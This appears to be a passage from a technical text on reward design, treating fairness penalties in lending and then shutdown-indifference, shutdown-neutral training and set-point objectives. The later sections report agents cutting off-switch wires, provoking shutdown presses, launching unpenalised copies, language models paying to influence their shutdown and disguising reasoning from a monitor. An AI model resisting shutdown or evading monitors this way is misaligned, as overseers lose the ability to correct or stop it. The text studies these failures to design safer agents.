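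Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value welfare as well as equality. They can accept that levelling down is better in one respect but reject it because the loss of welfare matters more. Others value equality for its effects, such as less stigma or conflict, and would want evidence that levelling down produces them. The formula above is pluralist in form, and λ sets how much welfare the designer would give up for equality. Many designers who choose a λ above 1 probably don't realise that they have taken a side on whether equality can justify a loss of welfare.

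Mittelstadt and colleagues think the evidence needed to justify levelling down is rarely available in machine learning. They propose minimum rates instead, such as a minimum share of cancers that the system must detect in every group. A minimum gives the designer no reason to lower the results of a group that is already above it.

### When a loan changes the borrower's prospects

A lender's decisions affect who qualifies for later loans, because borrowers who repay get better credit scores and those who default get worse ones. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how fairness rules affect a disadvantaged group in this situation.

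In their simulation, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

which is positive if ρ is above two thirds. The bank is more cautious. If a default costs it four times what a repayment earns, it makes a profit only when ρ is above 0.8.

Suppose a group has six applicants, whose repayment probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the bank lends to the most reliable first:

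| Loans made | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected change in the group's total score | 52.5 | 82.5 | 90 | 75 | 37.5 | −22.5 |

A bank that maximises only profit makes at most two loans, since it breaks even on the second. A fairness rule that leads to a third loan helps the group. With four or five loans, the group still improves, but less than with two, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. With six, the group's scores decline, which they call active harm. Stagnation is the boundary case, in which gains and losses cancel out.

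In Liu and colleagues' model, every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. They prove that, under this condition, a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score. Rules that require equal lending rates can cause the disadvantaged group's average score to rise, stagnate or fall. For some range of group sizes, these rules raise the group's lending rate moderately and improve its average score more than profit maximisation does. They lower the score when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population and the other group's profitable lending rate would be too high for it. The bank then earns most of its profit from the larger group, so it keeps that group's rate nearly unchanged and raises the smaller group's rate to match.

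Another common rule, equality of opportunity, requires a bank to lend to the same share of the people who would repay in each group. A bank following this rule can also make too many loans, and it sometimes makes fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit.

Liu and colleagues tried these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equality of opportunity and profit maximisation didn't. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, none of the rules lowered it, because the bank lent more cautiously to everyone and matching the groups' rates involved fewer risky loans.

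A gap penalty has similar effects to a strict rule, but their size depends on λ. As λ rises from zero, lending rates move from the most profitable levels towards full equality. Where full equality would cause a decline, a moderate λ could therefore help the group and a large one could harm it.

The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal doesn't affect the applicant's score. It also assumes that the bank judges people accurately. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group, it lends that group too little, so fairness rules are more likely to help.

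### How one rule can narrow or widen the gap

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) follows the feedback over many rounds, until the share of qualified people in each group settles. In its model, acceptance can help people become or stay qualified, for instance through better resources, or it can make them less motivated to do so.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.5 after being accepted and 0.2 after being rejected, while a qualified person stays qualified with probability 0.9 or 0.7. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the lender can't tell the two apart and accepts 30% of each. In every round 29% of the unqualified become qualified and 24% of the qualified lose their qualification, so the qualified share settles at

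0.29/(0.29 + 0.24) ≈ 55%

If a fairness rule raises the acceptance rate to 50%, the qualified share settles at 64%. If the effects of acceptance and rejection are swapped, so that acceptance lowers motivation, the same increase in acceptance reduces the qualified share from 72% to 64%.

Zhang and colleagues study groups that respond differently to lending decisions, but in which equally qualified people look the same to the lender regardless of group. They prove that equal acceptance rates and equality of opportunity both narrow the long-run gap in qualification, or at least don't widen it, when the main effect of acceptance is to help people become or stay qualified. The rules have the opposite effect when acceptance mainly reduces people's motivation to do so. If equally qualified people look different to the lender depending on their group, either rule creates a gap between groups that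 would otherwise become equally qualified.

These results assume that the process has only one resting point, but it may not settle there. In simulations based on criminal-justice records and run without any fairness rule, the rates under one kind of response kept oscillating in 29% of the 125 settings tried.

Decisions can also have too little effect to close a gap. In the leg-up example, rejecting everybody would bring the qualified share to 40%, and accepting everybody would bring it to 83%. If the other group's share can't fall below 85%, no acceptance rule will make the two equal. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing how people respond to decisions, for instance by supporting both accepted and rejected applicants. In their model, anything that makes people more likely to become or stay qualified raises their group's long-run qualified share.

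### Equality at each step or over time

When decisions have later effects, the designer has to choose whether to penalise the gap between groups at each step or the gap between their discounted returns. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent gives one group 1 now and the other 1.11 a step later. The groups receive unequal amounts at both steps, but their returns are about equal because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. Penalising the discounted gap at each step would give a total penalty of about 2, while penalising the gap in returns would give a penalty of about 0.

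Equality of discounted returns lets the agent help one group first and compensate the other later, possibly much later. The discount factor γ sets how much compensation is needed. At γ = 0.9, if the first group receives a reward of 1, the second must receive 1.11 one step later. After 20 steps it would have to receive 8.2, and anyone who had left by then would get nothing. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1.11 one step later is worth 1.10, so the first group would be behind. A designer who chose γ to control how far ahead the agent plans may want a different value for comparing groups.

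Equality at each step prevents such delays and guarantees equal returns, but it can be expensive. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) proves that forcing two groups' average scores to be almost equal after one step can cost a lender nearly all its profit, even if the groups start with very similar scores. Over many steps, the lender can instead invest in everyone whose score it expects to rise, including people on whom it loses money at first. In a simulation with a million people and 100 steps, this policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than either a policy that forced the expected gap to zero at every step or one that maximised immediate profit.

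The model makes this result more likely because it caps scores, so people at the maximum cannot rise further while others catch up. The proofs also assume that the better-off group's advantage lies partly among people worth selecting, and one assumes that failures are rare. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) reports a similar contrast over 200 simulated steps. Policies that were fair in the short term lost money overall, while a policy designed for long-run fairness made a profit with very little unfairness, though it earned less than a policy that ignored fairness.

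Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, compare groups by their discounted returns, where each loan offer counts as 1. They start from Liu and colleagues' finding that fairness rules can make matters worse if the designer ignores feedback, and ask how much a designer gains by modelling it. In their loan simulation, a repayment improves an applicant's record and a default worsens it. A refusal worsens it too, since the applicant may turn to a more expensive loan. The target was a gap of at most 0.10 in the discounted frequency of loan offers:

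| Policy | Gap | Bank's return |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.42 | 10.43 |
| Constraint that ignores feedback | 0.14 | 10.41 |
| Constraint that models feedback | 0.10 | 10.40 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 0 | 10.00 |

The constraint that ignored feedback missed the target but still removed most of the gap, so this experiment doesn't show a constraint making unfairness worse. With equality of opportunity, the difference was even smaller (0.11 compared with 0.10). Wen and colleagues chose several settings by hand, including the harm from a refusal, so the size of the benefit in real lending is unknown.

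Modelling feedback requires some knowledge of how decisions affect people later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that needs no formula for these effects. It learns from records of what happened to people after an earlier system's decisions, so it can only be used where such records exist.

### Rewarding the worst-off

Another option is to maximise the lower of the two outcomes. Under this objective, (6, 6) scores higher than (8, 5), while (8, 5) and (5, 5) score the same. A small extra reward for the total breaks the tie in favour of (8, 5), so the agent never gains by reducing the higher outcome to match the lower one. The idea of maximising the lower outcome comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who accepted inequalities if they benefit the worst-off.

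When two groups count equally and the gap penalty has λ = 1, the reward is exactly twice the lower score, so maximising it maximises the score of the worst-off group. Values of λ between 0 and 1 give a compromise between this objective and maximising the total. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) makes a similar compromise for any number of people, with a parameter that gives large losses increasing weight until only the largest matters.

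A pure worst-off objective, however, doesn't account for how much the others lose. It ranks (6, 6) above (100, 5), even though one group loses 94 and the other gains only 1. It also doesn't solve the feedback problem if it is based on the wrong measure. An agent that maximises the worse-off group's lending rate would make all six loans in the earlier example, and the group's scores would fall.

Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the expected improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, the bank makes three loans, the best number for that group, if the limit allows it. The other group's outcome isn't part of the objective, so the agent can't increase it by making that group worse off. However, a bad forecast of how loans affect scores could lead the bank to make the wrong loans.

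Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, compared several of these objectives in a lending simulator with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on census income data. Repaid loans make borrowers wealthier, and wealth and past approvals lead a group to apply more often. The lender's reward was its profit plus a fairness term, measured either on wealth or on approval rates among creditworthy applicants. These are the average results over ten runs for a learner that takes people's responses into account:

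| Fairness term | Measured on | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,181 | 7.50 |
| Gap penalty | Approvals | 1,087 | 7.44 |
| Worse-off group | Approvals | 208 | 6.71 |
| Total of both groups | Approvals | 535 | 6.76 |
| Gap penalty | Wealth | 47 | 4.91 |
| Worse-off group | Wealth | 3,082 | 1.27 |
| Total of both groups | Wealth | 1,956 | 4.72 |

The penalty on the approval gap had almost no effect on wealth. The training procedure raised λ while the gap was too large and lowered it once the gap closed. Approval rates became equal early on, λ fell to its minimum, and the lender went back to pursuing profit. Men started out wealthier and applied more, eventually filing four times as many applications as women. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at about 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%, but the approval rates didn't include women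 who had stopped applying. The penalty on the wealth gap remained active because that gap kept tending to reopen.

Palit and colleagues conclude that designers should penalise the wealth gap. Their results support measuring later outcomes instead of decisions, but the case against worst-off objectives is weaker. With the worst-off term on wealth, women's wealth grew about ten times as much as men's, leaving men as the worse-off group. An agent that was maximising the worse-off group's wealth would then have started helping the men, so the failure probably lies in the training. The apparently good result for the worst-off term on approvals, an average gap of 208, is also doubtful. Its standard deviation is 1,329, which is too large for ten gaps that are all positive, so large gaps in opposite directions probably cancelled out in the average.

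The effect of the wealth-gap penalty also depended on the learner. With an ordinary learner, the same penalty left an average gap of 745, and women's wealth grew about five times as much as men's. The simulator can't reproduce the harm that Liu and colleagues found, because a default costs the lender money but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. The main results give the gap and the relative growth of the two groups, but not how wealthy each became, so some of the improvement could be levelling down, with men gaining less than they would have without the penalty.

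## Terms that equalise the agent's own options

A gap penalty equalises what two groups of people receive. Designers also equalise the value of an agent's own options, usually so that it won't fight for one outcome over another. For example, an agent that earns more reward when it keeps running has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Making running and shutting down worth the same to the agent removes that reason.

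### Compensating the agent for an interruption

Suppose an agent expects a return of 10 if it carries on with its task, and 4 if an operator gives it a different task halfway through. If the operator does this with probability p, the expected return is

10(1 − p) + 4p = 10 − 6p

so the agent gains 0.6 for every ten percentage points by which it lowers p. Now the designer adds a payment of 6 whenever the switch happens. The expected return becomes 10(1 − p) + (4 + 6)p, which is 10 for every p, and the agent has no reason to cause the switch or to prevent it.

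Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, call this payment a corrective reward. At the moment of the change, it equals

expected return if the old reward had continued − expected return under the new reward

An agent with this payment provably acts optimally for the old reward until the change and for the new reward afterwards. The designer doesn't need to understand either reward, only to estimate how much the agent expects from each. But those estimates have to match the agent's own. Suppose the payment is 6 and the agent expects 4 from the new reward, so the change is worth 10 to it. If it expects 12 from carrying on with the old reward, it would sacrifice up to 2 to prevent the change. If it expects only 9, it gains 1 by causing the change.

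In one example, a robot at a concert venue gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar to anyone who has one. A robot rewarded for both jobs gives everybody a wristband, because that means more drinks to sell. If each wristband leads to a reward of 1 from later sales, a corrective reward given between the two jobs subtracts 1 per wristband. The robot then gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands, but it still serves whoever has one.

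Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a method that doesn't use a compensatory reward. Staff check the ID of a random 1% of the guests, and the drinks reward counts only for those guests. The robot can't tell in advance who they will be, so it has to judge everyone's age as well as it can. The method works only if the robot can't influence whom the staff check.

### Why the agent lets the off-switch fail

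A term that makes the agent expect the same reward whether or not it is interrupted removes its reason to resist interruption, but also its reason to protect the means of interruption. Suppose the interruption is a shutdown, and keeping the off-switch connected uses electricity, which reduces the agent's reward by 0.01. With the equalising term in place, the agent expects a reward of 10 if the switch stays connected and 10.01 if it cuts the wire, so it cuts the wire.

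The compensating reward also makes up for any damage the shutdown does. Suppose the agent can work carefully, with a return of 10 if it finishes and 4 if someone stops it, or quickly, with a return of 10.1 if it finishes and −100 if someone stops it. The compensating reward is 6 for the careful method and 110.1 for the quick one, so the agent gets 10 or 10.1 whether or not it is stopped, and it chooses the quick method however likely the shutdown is. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) draw on earlier work by Soares and colleagues to make the general point that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, and so has no incentive to keep its ability to shut down safely.

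This side effect can be useful. An agent that gets the same constant reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just as an agent that thinks heads can't happen would. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this effect to make the concert robot behave as if staff were going to check every guest.

They admit that the corrective reward is unstable, since an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose. They suggest adding a small bonus, ε, to fix this. In their setting the change comes at a fixed time, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to bring it about. But an agent can influence whether its off-switch is pressed. If the chance of a press is 0.2, keeping the switch connected is worth 0.2ε to the agent, which outweighs the electricity only if ε is above 0.05. With ε at 0.06, the agent would keep the switch connected, but it would also gain 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048 by making sure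 somebody presses it. It would therefore provoke people into pressing the switch if doing so lost it less than 0.048 in other reward.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids this temptation by paying the agent for its willingness to accept a change, whether or not a change ever comes. The agent can refuse any change to its goal at no cost. Its reward for an action is

value of the action under the original goal, if it refuses changes + δ if it accepts them

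where δ is a small bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and γ is 0, so it has nothing to gain from what its goal will be later.

In Hudson's example, an agent walks to a target across a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the requests. If the designer bans the agent from refusing requests, it makes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards it for shutting down on request, it walks back over the tile to trigger more requests. If the direct walk is worth 10, the detour is worth 9 and δ is 0.1, Hudson's reward gives the agent 10.1 for walking directly and accepting a request, and at most 9.1 for taking the detour. The agent has no reason to disable the requests because it could refuse one without losing reward, and it accepts because accepting gives slightly more reward than refusing.

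Hudson tested the method in gridworlds and, using only prompts, on language models. The prompts greatly reduced how often the models disguised their written reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. But the method doesn't stop an agent from disabling the off-switch to save electricity. Cutting the wire scores 10.01 under the original goal, which is still more than the direct walk. Hudson acknowledges that the reward doesn't deter an agent from blocking changes when doing so carries no penalty, and advises designers to attach at least a small penalty to any interference with the channel.

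### Rewards that shrink when the agent repeats a choice

Thornley and colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent has no settled preference about how long it runs. They train it on a series of identical runs and reduce the reward for any run length it has already chosen often. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The fraction (i − 1)/k is the number of times each length would have come up so far if all were used equally, so the exponent measures how far a length's count is above its equal share.

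With λ = 0.9, two lengths, and an agent that always collects everything it can, four runs go like this:

| Run | Always long | Alternating long and short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 |

The agent can't alternate between short and long runs, because the runs look the same to it. The best it can do is choose each length with equal probability, which earns 4.01 on average over four runs. Over the 64 runs that Thornley and colleagues used, this earns about 67, while always choosing the long run earns about 19. They prove that every policy with the highest expected return chooses the lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

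Their main test was a small grid with three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of available coin value the agent collects, given the length it chose. After 131,072 runs, ten agents with an ordinary reward averaged 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness. Ten agents with the shrinking reward averaged 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness, and learned to collect coins about as quickly.

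Dividing by m requires the designer to know the most the agent could earn at each length, which nobody knows for most real tasks. Thornley and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the division, giving one length a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, and lowering λ would widen that range. An agent with a score of 0.5 still chooses one length about 89% of the time.

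### From tossing a coin to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses run lengths at random is unlikely to resist shutdown at random, because a deployed agent chooses between sets of odds and never chooses a length outright. Resisting might mean a 1% chance of an early shutdown and a 99% chance of a late one, and allowing it might mean the reverse. They compare the agent to a customer who spins a wheel to decide the flavour of a free ice cream. A customer with no preference between the flavours wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

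Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length will, under some further conditions, refuse to pay for a change in the odds. One of the later tests on language models shows what this means. A model has to draft a speech for a mayor:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
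|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time changing them | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score changes the odds of shutdown, but a neutral model does not, because changing them lowers the score by a point whenever shutdown occurs.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gave 500 problems of this kind to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had trained the models with the shrinking reward on 2,048 simpler prompts, in which each option had a definite run length. On new prompts of the simpler kind, Qwen's probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. The problems with odds were unlike anything in the training, and the effect carried over only in part:

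| | Average probability of paying to change the odds | Problems where paying was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 23% | 0% |

The near-complete success that appears in the right-hand column reflects only which option each model was more likely to choose. If a trained Qwen sampled its answers, it would still give something up to influence its shutdown about three times in ten, whereas the theory predicts that it never would. The models also chose between written options, and their choices did not affect a real shutdown. An earlier version used a smaller Llama model and prompts that spelled out how to influence a human overseer. In that version, training lowered the rate at which the model did so from 91% to 47%.

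*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports tests on small neural networks in gridworlds they hadn't seen. Neutrality was about 0.75 with the shrinking reward and 0 with the ordinary reward. Usefulness was also higher, at 0.74 compared with 0.67 under one learning algorithm and 0.64 under another. Agents trained with the ordinary reward did better on their training grids, so the random choices may have helped by preventing the networks from memorising them.

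A neutral agent shares one weakness with an agent that receives a corrective reward. If disabling the off-switch would leave it slightly better off whether shutdown came early or late, the neutral agent should disable it. Thornley and colleagues rule this out by assuming that resisting shutdown always has some disadvantage for the agent. Cullen and colleagues tested such cases separately, and the trained Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this raised its score whether shutdown came early or late. The trained Llama was reluctant even then. Cullen and colleagues call this reluctance overgeneralising. It is a failure to follow the theory, although someone worried about agents resisting shutdown might prefer it.

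Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the loss of performance. If a short run yields one coin and a long run 100, an agent that always chooses the long run collects 100, while a neutral agent averages 50.5. Increasing the long run's yield can make the loss arbitrarily large, though with two lengths it never exceeds half of what the first agent collects. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with the best it could have done at the length it chose, and Cullen and colleagues agree that this isn't usefulness in the everyday sense. In the speech problem, neutrality lowers the expected score by half a point. Whether that is too much depends on how likely agents are to seriously resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence for that is still thin.

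Hudson objects on safety grounds. A neutral agent judges its plans separately for each length of time it might run, so it may prepare to keep running after a shutdown command as if that were certain, even when the chance is tiny.

### Keeping quantities near a target

A set-point objective rewards the agent for keeping one or more quantities close to target levels, as the body does with temperature and blood sugar. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use one to model how animals learn what to eat and drink. They measure the total deviation, which they call drive, as

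D = (|target₁ − level₁|ⁿ + |target₂ − level₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where n and m are constants that set how steeply the drive rises. The reward for each step is the reduction in drive, D(now) − D(next).

The reward at each step is the drop in the agent's drive, so at γ = 1 the intermediate values cancel and the total depends only on the first and last states. Suppose the drive starts at 10. On one route it goes to 2, then 0, and stays there. On another it stays at 10, rises to 20 and then drops to 0. The rewards are 8, 2 and 0 on the first route, and 0, −10 and 20 on the second. Both add up to 10, so the total reward doesn't favour the first route, even if a drive of 20 would kill an animal.

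With γ below 1, Keramati and Gutkin show that for routes ending at the target the return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start. The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by keeping the discounted sum of later deviations as low as possible. At γ = 0.9 the better route is worth 9.8 and the worse one 7.2. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be why animals discount the future at all. They compare it to an hour's hill walk between two fixed points, on which the walker wants to spend as little time as possible high up. The best plan is to go straight down and stay at the bottom until it is time to climb to the pick-up point.

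Like the variety bonus based on a plain change in topics, this reward has less effect as γ rises. The two routes differ by 2.6 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.28 at γ = 0.99, where a modest reward from another term could give the dangerous route the higher return. Subtracting D from the reward at every step ranks the routes in the same way and avoids this problem.

Other terms can also move the target. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food as a fixed bonus T on top of the reduction in drive. When the drive is the squared deviation and each helping adds K to the level, the agent behaves as if its target were higher by

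T/(2K)

Suppose the video app aims for 60 minutes of viewing a day, and the designer adds a bonus of 50 for each video watched. The set-point term still has a target of 60, but the agent now aims for 65 minutes with five-minute videos and 85 with one-minute clips, because the clips earn the bonus five times as often per minute.

### Whether a satisfied agent stops

Advocates of set-point objectives for AI argue that they remove the main reason for extreme behaviour. An agent told to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel, while one with a target of 100 paperclips gains nothing by making another. Having several targets also helps, especially if the penalties are squared deviations. Being 4 units off on one target gives a penalty of 16, while being 2 units off on each of two gives a total of only 8, so the agent has a reason to work on whichever target it is furthest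 from. Once everything is near its target, the agent can stop acting, and it loses less if somebody switches it off.

How much the agent rests depends on its environment. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that in the original model nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the agent only has to reach its targets once. They let the levels drift, as hunger does, so the agent has to keep working for as long as it exists.

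An agent that is already at its targets may still act because it expects to be moved away from them. Alcohol cools the body, and rats that regularly get a cue before an alcohol injection learn to warm themselves when the cue appears. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns the same response, because being slightly too warm now prevents a larger drop in temperature later. Similarly, an agent whose objective counts what happens after a shutdown has a reason to prevent the shutdown if it expects its paperclips to go missing afterwards.

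Critics also doubt that a bounded goal leads to bounded effort. An agent that is 99.99% sure there are 100 paperclips in the bin can still reduce the expected deviation from 100 by checking again or building a wall around the bin. A small penalty on effort would stop the agent from doing this itself, but it could rent a server and run a copy of itself, without the penalty, to guard the bin. Impact penalties have the same subagent problem, except that here the quantity the agent keeps constant is its own effort.

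Defenders of set points reply that whatever the copy does to the agent's other targets should count against the agent, and that a properly built copy would have the same targets and the same criteria for stopping. They concede that set points are only one of several properties a safe agent needs. The reply is reasonable as a specification, but the reward has to enforce it. An objective that measures only the paperclips and the agent's own effort doesn't count the resources the copy uses.

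### Testing the three designs

Each design makes the agent disregard something, and a test should check both that it disregards what the designer intended and what else it has stopped caring about:

| Design | What it holds equal | What the agent stops caring about | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective reward | Expected return with and without the event | Whether the event happens, and how much damage it does | Make the event more damaging and see whether the agent prepares for it |
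| Shrinking reward for repeated lengths | How often the agent chooses each run length | How much more a longer run would yield | Offer ways to change the odds of shutdown that cost something, cost nothing, or save something |
| Set points | Each quantity and its target | Any gain beyond the target and, at γ = 1, everything between the first and last states | Start the agent at its targets with spare resources and a way to launch other programs |

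For the two designs that concern shutdown, testing a range of penalties and bonuses is more informative than a single test. The designer gives the agent a way to disable the off-switch and varies the reward for doing so from a small penalty, through zero, to a small bonus. An agent that behaves as the theory predicts leaves the switch alone while there is a penalty and disables it once there is any bonus. If it disables the switch despite a penalty, the equality is off, perhaps because the designer's estimate of a return differs from the agent's. If it leaves the switch alone despite a bonus, as the trained Llama tended to, something other than the equality is keeping the agent from disabling the switch, and the designer needs to find out what before relying on it.

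The designer of a set-point agent should count the work done by everything the agent starts, as well as the agent's own work. If a test logs only the agent's own actions, an agent that stops acting when it reaches its targets will pass, even if a program it launched is still working.

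## Why these faults are missed before training, and how to review an objective

Competent people write objectives with these faults, and other competent people approve them, even though most of the faults look obvious once someone has worked out the numbers. For example, a variety bonus that subtracts its own average fades away, and a heavy gap penalty makes it worthwhile to serve one group worse.

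### Reading one term at a time

An objective is a list of terms, so a reviewer naturally checks whether each one rewards something good. This can miss problems, as research on self-driving cars shows. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. In 13 of them, the reward included terms for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or steering straight, and two more were arguable cases. Each term sounds sensible by itself, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

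Knox and colleagues admit that deciding which terms count as hints takes judgement, because nobody has written down the true objective of driving. They also devised eight checks for reward functions. The first three look for unsafe hints, disagreement with people about which of two drives is better, and too much tolerance for risk. Most, and often all, of the published functions failed the tests in these three checks. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving rewards were often inadequately formulated, and proposed work on a framework for validating them.

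In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state separately. But training maximises the sum of rewards, so rewards that look right individually can together specify the wrong task. The experts also overfitted their reward functions, tuning them until one particular learner behaved well, with no assurance that they would suit another.

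### How badly people predict feedback

Looking at the whole loop is harder than it sounds. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an experiment in which 49 people, including MIT students, economists and company presidents, managed a simulated industry that makes capital equipment. In each period they decided how much equipment to order, and their score was the average gap between the industry's capacity and the production it needed. The screen showed every variable. The only outside disturbance was a single rise in customers' orders, from 450 to 500 units per period.

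The task is difficult because the industry needs its own product, so ordering equipment to relieve a shortage adds to the demand and makes the shortage worse for a while. The best possible score was 19 (lower is better), and the average was 591, or 31 times as high. Excluding one disastrous game, the average was still about 23 times the optimum. Only four people brought the industry back into balance before the simulation ended.

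Sterman then fitted a simple ordering rule to their decisions, which replaces worn-out equipment and corrects part of any shortfall. The rule explained 85% of the variation in what people ordered. It produced the same wild swings in the full simulation, but restored balance quickly and without swings when Sterman cut the link from orders to demand. The subjects' method was therefore reasonable for a world that doesn't respond to their actions. A reviewer who reads a reward term as a fixed measure imagines the same kind of world.

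People also tend to misidentify the cause. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), Sterman reported on 44 players in 11 teams running a simulated beer supply chain. Customers' orders doubled once and then stayed constant, but the teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple rule that used the same information. Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused.

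People find accumulation difficult even without any feedback. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, showed 173 students on an MIT graduate course a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a shop each minute. Almost all could find the minute when the most people entered (96%) or left (95%). Only 44% could find when the shop was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when the net flow in or out was greatest.

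A reviewer of the video app could easily make the same mistake. Suppose 2% of users a month slip into a feed with only one topic, and the rate then falls to 1%. If nobody escapes, the number of such users is still growing, even though the problem seems to be going away on a chart of the monthly rate.

The evidence has some limits. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the graphs may have hidden what people understood, although Cronin and colleagues found that other displays didn't help much. In later experiments with the beer game, players improved significantly with practice. Designers seldom get that practice, because each new objective has different loops and the results may take months to arrive.

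### Tests that end too soon

One typical player in Sterman's equipment game still faced a growing shortage in year 12. A reviewer who stopped the game there would have seen a manager responding sensibly to high demand. Within four years, capacity had overtaken demand. It kept rising because the earlier orders were still arriving, and it peaked at more than 1,600 units, up from 500 at the start.

The loop gain, g, shows how long a test has to be. If the original change counts as the first round, a test of n rounds shows a share

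1 − gⁿ

of the final effect. At a gain of 0.5, four rounds show 94% of it. At 0.9, four rounds show only 34%, and it takes 22 rounds to show 90%. With monthly retraining, that is almost two years. The loops that do the most in the end therefore look the least finished in a short test.

A short test can also give a good result that later reverses, as in the majority-vote runs whose accuracy rose for hundreds of steps before it collapsed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites two other studies in which the training reward and the true objective improved together until the true objective suddenly fell.

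### A small change that reverses the best policy

Reviewers might hope that a nearly correct objective will produce nearly correct behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states where this fails badly:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
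- The next state is a means to the goal. The reward there is −1, and the agent can stay or move on.
- The goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other states. It earns 99 every 102 steps, an average of 0.97 per step. An agent that stops at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

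Now suppose the designer confuses how good a state is with how promising it is. The promise of a state is its value, which counts the rewards that the agent can expect from there on. If the common state has a value of 0, the means has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99, since the means is one step from a reward of 100. The designer's formula mixes in a small share β of value:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

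| Share of value, β | Average mistaken reward for staying at the means | Average mistaken reward for always moving on | True average under the better-paid policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
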